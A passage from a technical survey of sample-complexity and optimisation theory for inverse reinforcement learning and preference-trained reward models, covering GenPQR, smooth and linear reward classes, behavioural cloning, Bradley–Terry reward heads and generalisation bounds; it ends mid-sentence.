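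The proof of the K^(−1/8) rate also has a gap. It relies on the claim that when an update brings the Q-weights closer to their target, the squared distance falls by no more than the squared length of the update. But an update of length 0.1 that moves the weights from distance 1 to distance 0.9 reduces the squared distance by 0.19, and its squared length is only 0.01. A repair would have to track how far the target moves each time the reward changes, which calls for small reward steps, but the suggested ones are large. For 100 million rounds, the step size is about 0.1 for the reward and one millionth for Q, if we read the paper's exponent as 1/8. The printed exponent is −1/8, which is outside the paper's own permitted range.

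Zhang, Zeng and colleagues assume that under every policy the process visits all its states and the influence of its starting point fades exponentially fast. A policy that always keeps a robot in place violates this assumption, although the algorithm's own policies give every action some probability. They also assume that the visited state-action pairs are spread out, and that soft Q-learning on the linear model is stable.

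Q-learning controls only an average error over the states in its data, but the theorem bounds the policy's largest error over all states and actions. The average can be small even when a rare state has a large error. If one state in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the root-mean-square error is 0.01. The proof uses the average as an upper bound on the maximum, which is not valid here, so the guarantee for rarely visited states needs a further argument or a stronger assumption about exploration.

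### Which optimum is global

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues claim in their abstract that their algorithm "provably achieves global optimality". Their theorems concern L̂, the likelihood of the demonstrations in the data set. For example, if 7 of 10 demonstrated trajectories go right, the model at the global optimum of L̂ predicts a 70% chance of going right.

A corollary extends the claim to the population likelihood L. It states that the shortfall is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

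n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/(ε² W² (1 − γ)²)

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives 8 demonstrations for a network of 1,000 units and 0.07 for one of 10,000. It must be wrong, because a learner cannot know the expert's preferences without data. The W² factor comes from assuming that the log-likelihood varies by at most 1/(W(1 − γ)) between trajectories, but averaging over W units does not justify this assumption. Without that factor, the formula gives 7.4 million demonstrations. It would still need a capacity term, because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a reward learned from the same data.

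Neither likelihood identifies the true reward, because of potential shaping. If a network is wide enough to express both an optimal reward and a shaped version of it, the likelihood has at least two global optima. Near-concavity does not make the optimum unique, contrary to what Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argue, because a concave function can be flat at its maximum, and shaping makes the likelihood flat there.

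The corollary also assumes that the true reward of "an action" is known. If this means one action in every state, the assumption removes the ambiguity for a noisy expert in a known environment, since shaping would change those known rewards. If it means a single state-action pair, most of the ambiguity remains. Either way, the corollary's conclusion is about likelihood, and bounding the reward's error would take another step.

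### Results on simulated robots

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with one expert trajectory per task. The table gives total task reward, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 21 | −2 | −14 | 760 |
| GAIL | 2,758 | 3,255 | 1,023 | 1,108 |
| f-IRL | 2,994 | 4,650 | 4,483 | 4,854 |
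| IQ-Learn | 3,546* | 5,043 | 5,134* | 4,363* |
| One-step maximum likelihood | 3,263 | 5,075 | 5,182 | 4,920 |
| Expert | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 |

f-IRL fits a reward by matching the states that the expert visits, and IQ-Learn learns Q directly and derives the reward from it. The asterisks mark numbers copied from IQ-Learn's original paper. The new method comes first on three tasks and reaches between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's score. Its lead over the runner-up is small on all three. On Ant it is 66 points, and f-IRL's own results there vary by about 214.

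These results are good evidence that the method imitates well from little data, but they do not test the theorem. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, far from the infinite-width limit. The robots' actions are continuous, while the theory assumes a finite set. Each round of the experiments ran ten episodes of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, instead of one Q-learning step. The scores measure the policy's success at the task, so they do not measure whether the learned reward resembles the true one.

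### Do practical networks stay near their start?

Many researchers doubt that the lazy regime explains why neural networks work. Suppose a reward depends on a single direction in a 100-dimensional input. An ordinary network can turn its units towards that direction and learn a useful feature. In the lazy regime, the units barely turn, so the network has to build the reward from the random directions it started with.

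Chizat and colleagues ran a similar test in 100 dimensions, with data generated by three ReLU units. Lazy networks fitted the training data but predicted new data worse than non-lazy ones. Convolutional networks for image recognition also did worse in the lazy regime. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) notes that the linear model often fails at practical widths because it does not capture how the weights change during training.

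The same paper also gives the usual reply that fine-tuning is different. A pretrained model's weights often change relatively little during fine-tuning, so the expansion around their pretrained values can remain accurate. The features in that expansion are gradients of a model that has already learned a great deal, so they are no longer random.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep the network's weights near their pretrained values by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the two. They prove that this distance stays within a limit proportional to 1/λ, however long training lasts. A larger λ makes the linear model a more accurate approximation of the network but can prevent the network from fitting the task, and they report that performance suffered at λ = 50. Their bound on the difference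 between the network and its linear model grows with training time, so it is most informative for short runs. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists applications of the linear model, from continual learning to editing models by adding and subtracting weight changes.

Without such a penalty, the evidence is mixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) extends the infinite-width theory to pretrained models and examines when fine-tuning follows it on 14 language tasks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues interpret the results as showing that linear behaviour does not always appear and that a meaningful prompt is critical for it. A developer could check whether a particular reward model behaves linearly by training its linearised version on the same data and comparing the two models' predictions. The 2026 theorem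 would not make this check unnecessary, because it assumes a squared-error loss, while reward models are usually trained to maximise the likelihood of human comparisons.

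## Error rates for linear, smooth and general reward classes, 2025 and 2026

Three analyses from 2025 and 2026 study statistical error, whereas the theory of very wide networks is mainly about optimisation error. They assume that the learner can find the best fit to its data, and the number of states does not appear in their bounds. All three assume the noisy expert with temperature β, but they restrict the unknown functions differently. One allows any function class of limited capacity, one requires functions that vary smoothly with the state, and one requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

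### Log-probabilities plus shaping

Let V(s) be the noisy expert's value in state s, including the entropy bonus. The expert's policy is then π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), so β ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states,

r(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states)

The last two terms together form a shaping term. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove that replacing V with any other function f of the state gives another reward with the same optimal policy, and that every reward compatible with that policy has this form.

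In the example with the states Left and Right and β = 1, an expert in Right at the last step stays with probability 0.731. The log-probabilities are −0.313 for staying and −1.313 for switching, and V is 1.313. Adding V to each log-probability gives back the original rewards of 1 and 0.

The demonstrations determine the log-probabilities, which can be estimated by ordinary supervised learning. They don't determine f, so the learner has to choose it by some other rule. The simplest choice is f = 0, which makes the reward β ln π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under this reward as under the true one, as long as the transition rule and discount factor stay the same. The choice of f matters for interpreting the reward or using it under different dynamics.

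### Classification, then regression

The same paper introduces a method called Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), which fixes f by a *normalisation*. In every state, the user specifies a weighted average of the rewards:

sum over actions of μ(a|s) × r(s, a) = g(s)

The weights μ are non-negative and add up to 1, and g is a known function. If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action is an *anchor* with a known reward. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero in this way. The anchor may differ from state to state. If μ instead weights all actions equally, their average reward is known.

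GenPQR then takes three steps, written here for β = 1.

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action, and let u(s, a) be its log-probability.
2. Find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ × (average over next states of the μ-weighted average of Q).
3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (μ-weighted average of Q in s) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 has exactly one bounded solution, which is the value of following the policy μ when the reward is u − g. Substituting that solution into step 3 gives u plus a shaping term, so the returned reward is compatible with the estimated policy. This reward's weighted average is g(s) by construction. The paper shows that no other bounded reward meets both conditions.

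This uniqueness depends on the normalisation being true. In the two-state example, GenPQR returns the original rewards if we correctly assume that whichever action leads to Left earns zero. If we instead assume that staying earns zero in both states, which is false in Right, it returns 2 for switching to Right at the first step, 0 for staying there and −1 for leaving. All four plans keep their original totals, so the expert's behaviour does not reveal the mistake.

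### How the errors combine

The GenPQR bound keeps the errors of the two fitting stages separate. Measured as root-mean-square errors over the observed state-action pairs, they satisfy

reward error ≤ √C₁ × [Q error + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × log-probability error]

C₁ is the largest ratio between μ's probability for an action and the expert's. C₂ multiplies C₁ by two further ratios, which measure how well the data cover the states that μ would reach and how well those states cover the next states in the data. If μ is the expert's own policy and the data come from its long-run distribution, both constants are 1, and at γ = 0.9 the bound multiplies the log-probability error by 10. If μ always takes an anchor action that the expert takes 16% of the time, both constants are at least 6.25, and the bound multiplies the error by at least 59. A rarely taken anchor action can therefore greatly reduce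 accuracy even if its reward is known exactly.

Step 2 can use any method for estimating the value of a policy from recorded data. The paper analyses *fitted Q-evaluation*, which starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side of the equation for each observed transition, and fits a new Q to those numbers by regression. It repeats this K times. The starting error shrinks as γ^K, which is below 0.00003 after 100 rounds at γ = 0.9. If the function class is not Bellman complete, every round adds an approximation error that more data cannot remove. The GenPQR bound includes this error in the total, whereas OPT-AIL's proof required it to be zero.

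For classes of limited capacity, the reward error is then of order

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [approximation error + √(D₁/n) + √(D₂/(p × n))]

up to logarithms. Here n counts observed transitions, D₁ and D₂ are the capacities of the Q class and the policy class, and p is the smallest probability that the expert or the classifier gives to any action. For weighted sums of k features, the capacity is about k. The factor 1/p appears because a small error in a probability near zero is a large error in its logarithm.

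Suppose both capacities are 20, γ is 0.9, the coverage constants and hidden constants are 1, and there is no approximation error. Reaching a reward error of 0.1 then takes about 1.8 million transitions if p = 0.25 and 24 million if p = 0.01. Since p cannot exceed 1/A, where A is the number of actions, the bound still depends on the number of actions, though not on the number of states. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives at least 10 billion transitions. Real language models give most tokens far less than an equal share of the probability, which would raise the number further.

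### Comparison with DeepPQR

GenPQR extends DeepPQR (Geng et al., 2020). DeepPQR needs one fixed anchor action, whose value it learns only from transitions in which the expert took that action. It then runs another regression to estimate the reward. GenPQR learns from all transitions and gets the reward by subtraction. The DeepPQR bound covers a specific neural-network architecture and requires the estimated policy to be accurate for every state and action. The GenPQR bound covers general classes and requires accuracy only on average over the data.

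The GenPQR paper compares the two methods in DeepPQR's synthetic environment, giving both the same estimated policy so that only the later stages differ. The table shows the mean squared error of the reward over 100 random seeds.

| Trajectories | Anchor action | Transitions with the anchor | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | rare | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | rare | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
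| 2,500 | common | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR nearly disappears when the anchor action is common, as expected if DeepPQR's errors come from having too few anchor transitions. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, anchor transitions fell to about 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another experiment used a second data set to estimate the normalisation instead of assuming it. This data set contained states and noisy rewards but no actions, as a hospital's records of outcomes under standard care might. Regressing reward on state gives the average reward under the expert's policy, which can serve as g when μ is that policy. With 5,000 such trajectories and 20 actions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. With only 100 trajectories, the extra data made no clear difference.

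These measurements concern the reward itself, which is not tested in most imitation experiments. But the simulated reward satisfied every normalisation that the methods assumed. In an application, the user would have to justify the anchor or collect the outcome data, and more behavioural data would not help with either.

### Smooth functions

Belomestny and colleagues choose f differently. Among all compatible rewards, they select the one with the smallest average square over the state-action pairs the expert visits, and call it the canonical least-squares reward. In a problem with only the last choice in Right, this reward is 0.27 for staying and −0.73 for switching. The gap between the actions is still 1, but the reward now averages zero under the expert's choices. The learner does not need to know any reward in advance, and it is not guaranteed to find the true one.

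This choice also keeps errors small. Geometrically, the canonical reward is what remains of β ln π after removing everything that shaping could produce. Removing the same component from an estimated and a true log-probability cannot move them further apart, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the GenPQR bound does not appear. For a policy class with D parameters, the squared reward error is of order

β² × [smallest KL error achievable in the class + D × t/n]

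up to factors logarithmic in n, 1/δ and the smallest action probability. The data are n steps of one long demonstration, and t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the process forgets where it was.

If a class of fixed size contains the expert's policy, the squared error falls as 1/n. The problem is harder when states are points in a d-dimensional cube and the learner knows only that Q has smoothness q. If q = 2, for example, the slopes of Q exist and change at a limited rate. No class of fixed size contains all such functions, so the class has to grow with the amount of data.

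The resulting rate comes from balancing two errors. Suppose we divide the cube into cells of side h and fit a simple polynomial in each one. The polynomials miss the true function by about h^q, so the squared approximation error is h^(2q). There are h^(−d) cells, each with a few coefficients to estimate, so the squared sampling error is about h^(−d)/n. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2q+d)), which makes the squared error

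n^(−2q/(2q+d))

Belomestny and colleagues obtain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with sparse ReLU networks, in which most weights are zero. These networks can approximate smooth functions about as efficiently as the polynomials can. In the full formula, the effective amount of data is n/(β²A × t), so the bound again depends on the number of actions, A.

When q = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes 10^(1 + d/4) times as much data. The next table lists values of this factor.

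| Input dimension d | Exponent of n | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67 | 32 times |
| 10 | −0.29 | 3,200 times |
| 100 | −0.04 | 10²⁶ times |
| 4,096 | −0.001 | 10¹⁰²⁵ times |

This is the *curse of dimension*. The bound no longer contains S, but the number of cells needed to cover a cube grows exponentially with d and affects the bound in much the same way. More smoothness helps only if q is very large. At d = 4,096, limiting the increase to a factor of 100 would require q = 2,048. With q = 2, even halving each side of the cube is worthwhile only when n reaches about 2⁴¹⁰⁰, or 10¹²³⁴. For smaller samples, the best strategy in this argument is to fit one polynomial to the whole cube.

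A better algorithm cannot improve the exponent in general. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for a related family of rewards, in which the learner already knows the shaping function f. Knowing f removes the ambiguity, so the difficulty that remains is estimating the expert's policy. The lower bound does not directly concern the canonical reward, whose shaping term depends on the policy. It also applies only when n is large enough and contains an unspecified constant that depends on d, so it doesn't give a usable minimum for a problem with thousands of inputs.

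The upper bound for the canonical reward assumes that the learner can compute the shaping component exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution over states. Belomestny and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates the necessary averages from the trajectory. This version approximates the transitions with m basis functions, such as splines, which adds a reward error proportional to m^(−q/d) × γ/(1 − γ). With q = 2, halving that error takes 32 times as many basis functions in d = 10 dimensions and about 10⁶¹⁶ times as many in d = 4,096.

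### Could low intrinsic dimension help?

High-dimensional data often have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. A camera image of a robot arm may have a million pixels, but if only six joints move, the possible images form a six-dimensional surface. Statisticians have proved that, in ordinary regression, suitable methods can learn at a rate set by the dimension of such a surface rather than the number of coordinates. If the same held here and the surface had 10 dimensions, cutting squared error tenfold would take 3,200 times as much data, however many coordinates the data had.

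The lower bound does not rule out a better rate when the states lie on a thin surface, because its proof excludes that case by assuming that every action can lead to every region of the cube with a probability density above some minimum. The upper bound does not establish the better rate either, because its networks have to approximate Q on the whole cube. A proof would need networks that adapt to an unknown surface and transitions that keep the process on it.

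It would also not be enough for the reward to depend on only a few quantities, because the smoothness assumption concerns Q. If a robot's reward depends only on its position, its Q still depends on its speed, battery charge and anything else that affects where it can go next. The relevant dimension is the number of quantities on which Q depends.

Even a large reduction in dimension could leave a very slow rate. With q = 2, cutting the error tenfold takes a million times the data if the intrinsic dimension is 20, and 10¹¹ times if it is 40. If the states only lie near a surface, the full dimension determines the rate again once the learner needs finer detail than the thickness of the layer around that surface. Low intrinsic dimension could therefore make the rate practical for a robot with a few joints. For text, this is a hypothesis that would need its own measurements and its own theorem,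 because the transitions in Belomestny and colleagues' analysis have probability densities, while adding a token to a text has a deterministic outcome.

### Linear rewards and maximum likelihood

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the dimension of the state by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s, a) of k known features. The designer may supply the features or take them from a pretrained network, and the state and action spaces can be almost anything, including continuous ones. The learner knows the transition rule and minimises

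(highest achievable reward plus β × entropy under w) − w·(average feature totals in the demonstrations)

In *min-max IRL*, the learner looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best policy. The gradient is the difference between the model's feature totals and the expert's, as in the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

Min-max IRL is closely related to maximum likelihood. For every trajectory,

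min-max loss + luck = −β × (log-likelihood of the actions)

where luck is the sum, over steps, of the value of the state that was reached minus the average value of the states that could have been reached. Luck averages zero over the expert's behaviour, so the two methods agree when data are unlimited. If the starting state is fixed and every action has a certain outcome, luck is exactly zero and they agree on every data set. Writing text after a fixed prompt is an example.

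When outcomes are random, the methods can give different answers on finite data. The min-max loss is always convex, but the negative log-likelihood may not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, two actions and a single trajectory, where the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one pair of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A descent method could therefore get stuck on one side of this rise.

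### The curvature matrix and the 1/n rate

The *curvature matrix* contains the second derivatives of the min-max loss at the best weights. With deterministic transitions, it equals the covariance of the feature totals under the model's policy, divided by β. Curvature is high in a direction if that combination of features varies a lot between trajectories. It is zero if changing the weights in that direction leaves behaviour unchanged, as shaping does.

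Suppose an expert makes a single choice between staying and switching, with β = 1 and one weight w, the reward for staying. If w = 1, the expert stays 73% of the time and the curvature is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. With 1,000 demonstrations, the typical error in w is about 0.07. If w = 5, the expert stays 99.3% of the time, the curvature is 0.0066, and the typical error is 0.39. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour multiply the squared error by the curvature, which gives about 0.001 in both cases. Their guarantee therefore allows large errors in a weight when changing it barely affects the expert's behaviour.

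The bound falls as 1/n because the loss is curved near its minimum. Feature averages over n demonstrations are off by about 1/√n, which tilts the loss slightly and moves its minimum by a distance of the same order. Near the true minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the loss at the new point is only about 1/n higher. Earlier arguments bounded the loss everywhere at once and obtained 1/√n. The new argument requires that the curvature not change too quickly. Moving the weights by a distance x changes the curvature by at most a factor of exp(Bx/β), where B limits how far a trajectory's features can be from their expected value under the policy.

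The *effective dimension* summarises how much noise the curvature has to contain. It is the trace of the covariance of the expert's feature totals times the inverse of the curvature matrix. If the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, it equals βk. Random transitions increase it, because feature totals then vary through luck as well as choice. With λ for the smallest curvature and feature totals of length at most 1, the squared weight error, measured with the curvature, is of order

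(effective dimension) × ln(1/δ)/n + ln²(1/δ)/(λn²)

The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is of order 1/β times this, plus a misspecification term. For a correct model with deterministic transitions, classical large-sample theory gives an average divergence of k/(2n), where k is the number of features and n the number of demonstrations. With 20 features, a divergence of 0.01 requires about 1,000 demonstrations, and 0.005 requires about 2,000.

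The gain is smaller for the policy's value. The usual conversion takes the square root of the KL divergence, so the loss of value shrinks only as 1/√n. If the test reward is one of the linear rewards, the older feature-matching argument gives a similar rate directly.

The misspecification term is the KL divergence between the expert and the best policy that any reward in the class can produce. More data do not reduce it, and it can add up over an episode. If the best linear reward has a divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the total is 1, and the conversion from divergence to loss allows a loss of up to 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. When no linear reward fits the expert exactly, there are no true weights, so the estimated weights converge to the best available approximation.

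For a correct model with deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve how the error bound depends on k and n. Even if the learner knows the weights to within an arbitrarily small region, its squared error is at least c × βk/n with probability one half, for some expert in the region and large enough n. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, while the corresponding constant in their upper bound is about 15 at δ = 0.05, so the numbers of demonstrations given by the two bounds differ by a factor of about 100,000.

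### How many demonstrations before the rate applies

The theorem holds only once n passes a threshold, because the sampled minimum has to be close enough to the true one for the curvature to be nearly constant between them. If transitions are deterministic, the model is correct, and the temperature and the bound on the feature totals are both 1, the threshold is of order

4k × ln(1/δ)/λ

With k features, the smallest curvature λ is at most 1/k, because the curvatures in k perpendicular directions add up to the total variance of the feature vector, which is at most 1 here. The threshold therefore grows at least as fast as k². For k = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, it is about 200 million demonstrations if the hidden constant is set to 1, and about 5 billion with the explicit constants from the proof. If some features hardly vary across trajectories, λ is far below 1/k and the threshold is even higher.

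The k² growth depends on the model being correct. If the expert is more consistent than the best model in the class, the effective dimension can be well below βk, and the formula then guarantees only growth proportional to k.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a global version with no threshold. It multiplies the bound on the KL divergence by up to 1 + 2B‖w‖/β, where ‖w‖ is the largest permitted length of the weights and B is 2 when transitions are deterministic and feature totals have length at most 1. In the example with k = 4,096 and weights of length at most 1, the estimation part of the bound falls to 0.1 at about 2.5 million demonstrations. The global version therefore gives useful guarantees with far fewer demonstrations than the billions required by the sharper theorem.

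With unit weights and a temperature of 1, total rewards differ by at most 2 between trajectories, so the expert acts almost at random. A learner that ignored the data and returned zero weights would have a divergence of at most 2, and the global bound exceeds 2 until there are about 120,000 demonstrations. With weights of length up to 64, the same calculation gives about 155 million demonstrations, as long as no direction is almost flat.

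### Inverse reinforcement learning or cloning?

All three analyses start from the expert's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning also estimates. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning needs fewer demonstrations than the older theory suggested if it maximises the log-likelihood of the expert's actions and the policy class contains the expert.

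The older analysis bounds the average error rate per step by about ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Because mistakes can compound over an episode, this allows a loss of order H² ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues instead analyze the probability of the whole trajectory. A policy that makes occasional mistakes gives a low probability to a long sequence of correct actions, so longer demonstrations provide more evidence against it. For a deterministic expert, the chance of any departure during the episode is of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which reduces the loss to order H ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

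With a million candidate policies, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, a loss of at most 10 takes about 170 demonstrations under the new bound and 17,000 under the old one, if the constants in both bounds are 1. This reduction requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step. If each step has separate parameters, the factor H² returns.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, rescaling rewards so that the maximum total was the same at every horizon. For a given number of demonstrations, the walking policy did about equally well at every horizon, and the game policy did slightly better at longer ones. Their results for text generation were less clear-cut. They also prove that a random expert can make the factor H² unavoidable when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The noisy expert in the three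 IRL analyses is random, so the better result for deterministic experts does not automatically apply to it.

Knowing the environment does not by itself give IRL a faster rate than cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that cloning also achieves a k/n rate when the expert's log-probabilities are linear in k features, up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Which method needs fewer demonstrations depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. A taxi driver's choice at a junction depends on the whole route ahead, so a policy based on a few features of the next road would fit poorly, while Ziebart and colleagues' reward needed only 22 weights. A reflex may be easier to describe as a response than as the pursuit of a goal.

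Continuous control is one setting where knowing the dynamics can matter a great deal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, in which the errors of a broad group of cloning methods grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. Feature matching requires planning, which cloning does not, but it avoids this growth if the true reward lies in the class and the demonstrations allow an accurate estimate of its average, because the learner can plan to stay close to the expert's totals.

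The rates below measure different errors, so a smaller expression does not necessarily mean a better method.

| Work | Target | Main assumptions | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | The reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation | The normalisation is true; every action has probability at least p; the data cover the states that μ reaches | Squared error (D₁ + D₂/p)/((1 − γ)²n), times coverage constants, plus approximation error |
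| Belomestny and colleagues | The canonical least-squares reward | Q has smoothness q on a d-dimensional cube; the process mixes; the shaping component is computed exactly | Squared error n^(−2q/(2q+d)) |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Reward weights, and KL divergence between trajectories | The reward is linear in k features; the transition rule is known and deterministic | k/n for both at β = 1, plus a misspecification term for the divergence |
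| Foster and colleagues | Value of the cloned policy | The policy class contains a deterministic expert and shares parameters across steps | Loss of value H ln\|Π\|/n |

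## Sample bounds for large reward models trained on comparisons, 2023 to 2026

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound requires a list of known features. Developers of large reward models take their features from a pretrained language model and train on people's comparisons of responses instead of demonstrations.

### How developers train a reward model

A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in some models. Its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace the last layer with a *scalar head*, which has one weight per number and outputs a single reward, w·φ(prompt, response), where w is the list of weights and φ is the list of numbers from the rest of the network.

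The training data are n comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the usual formula for noisy choice between two responses. With β = 1, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training minimises the average of −ln σ(gap), which maximises the likelihood of the labels.

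Suppose the network gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first response and 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second. A gradient step moves the head's weights along the difference between the two feature vectors, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. In full fine-tuning, the step also changes the rest of the network, and therefore φ.

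### A bound for the scalar head

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward model in which φ stays fixed and training adjusts only the head. They assume that the true reward is linear in φ, that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that features and weights have limited length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

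typical error in a predicted gap ≤ C × √((k + ln(1/δ))/(α²n))

The typical error is the root-mean-square error over the n pairs that people compared. Zhu and colleagues write it as a norm of the error in w, weighted by a matrix of feature differences from the data. If both responses in every comparison have the same length, the weight on length can't be estimated from the data, and errors in that weight don't affect the norm. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward may still depend on such a weight, and Zhu and colleagues give an example where the policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

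C is an unspecified constant, and α equals 1/(2 + exp(T) + exp(−T)), where T is the largest possible gap between two rewards. Their lemma for pairs has T/2 in place of T, but two rewards within T/2 of zero can differ by T, and their theorem for rankings split into pairs uses T. The table sets C to 1, k to 4,096 and δ to 0.05.

| Largest gap T | Choices of the better response at that gap | 1/α² | Comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 |
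|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 26 | 11 million |
| 2 | 88% | 91 | 37 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 23,000 | 9 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 490 million | 200 trillion |

The growth is exponential because labellers almost always agree about a pair with a large gap, so their choices reveal very little about how large the gap is. The bound also treats every pair as if it had the largest gap. Classical large-sample theory gives 1/α instead of 1/α², which reduces the 9 billion to about 62 million. A data set with many close pairs would need even fewer.

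Labellers often rank several responses to a prompt, and developers split each ranking into pairs. Ranking seven responses gives 21 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, and n in the bound still counts rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting whole rankings gives a less variable estimate in large samples than fitting the pairs. Their experiments use simulated data, so they give no number for a real reward model.

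### What fixed features assume

With φ fixed, finding the best head is a convex problem, so training can reach the optimum. This assumes, however, that the pretrained features already express human preferences. If the network gives nearly the same 4,096 numbers to a correct proof and to a copy with one wrong sign, no head with weights of moderate size can give them clearly different scores, however many comparisons it learns from. Zhu and colleagues say they hold φ fixed for simplicity, and acknowledge in a footnote that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, could train it further.

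Full fine-tuning could learn to separate the two proofs, but the proof of the bound then fails in several places. The features now depend on the labels, so the matrix of feature differences changes during training. The loss is no longer convex in the weights, so training may not maximize the likelihood. k no longer measures the model's flexibility, because every weight in the network can change.

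If the network's weights stay close to their pretrained values, the linear model of fine-tuning again gives fixed features. But it has one feature per weight, so k rises from 4,096 to several billion. A bound based on norms could avoid depending on k if the weights move only a short distance, but a developer would have to measure that distance.

### Seven billion weights and one million comparisons

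A reward model's error can be measured as the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. A standard capacity bound limits the difference between this error on the training pairs and on new pairs to the order of √(p/n), where p is the number of weights and n is the number of training comparisons. For 7 billion weights and one million comparisons, √(p/n) is about 84, although the error itself cannot exceed 1. If each weight takes 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 112 billion possible networks, and the formula for a finite number of candidates gives 197. With 7 billion weights, √(p/n) falls below 1 only after 7 billion comparisons and reaches 0.1 at 700 billion.

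Sharper constants would not solve the problem, because these are *uniform* bounds, which must hold for every network in the class at once. Memorising a million labels takes at most a million bits, and seven billion weights can store far more. The class therefore almost certainly contains a network that orders every training pair correctly but does no better than chance on new pairs. That network has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0.5, so a valid uniform bound cannot be much below 0.5, even if training finds an excellent network. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) states more generally that bounds based on Rademacher complexity or the VC dimension, another measure of capacity, are often vacuous for large language models. Spectral bounds replace the number of weights with a product of layer norms, which can be just as large.

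A held-out test avoids the capacity problem altogether. The developer finishes training, then draws 10,000 new comparisons and counts the errors. Only one candidate is under test, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly:

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 10,000)) = 0.0136

If a developer tests a reward model on 10,000 comparisons held out from training, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, for a network of any size. If the developer uses the same comparisons to choose the best of 100 versions, the margin grows to 2.0 points.

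The test covers only comparisons like those in the sample, with similar prompts, responses from the same models and labels from the same kind of people. It does not cover the responses of a later policy. The test also requires the 10,000 comparisons to be independent, and they are not if many share a prompt.

Label errors are a further limit. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used data set, are noise. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, a reward model that agreed with 70% of them would rank 90% of the pairs correctly, and the margin would double to 2.7 points. If labellers instead made systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, a model could score well by making the same errors. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the rewards, not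 their size.

### Bounds from compression

The strongest reason for optimism about theory comes from bounds that treat some networks differently from others. The argument for M candidates divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them. A *compression bound* gives a larger share to candidates with short descriptions. The theorist chooses a file format before seeing the data, and a model whose file has C bits receives a share of 2^(−C). If the length C is also fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

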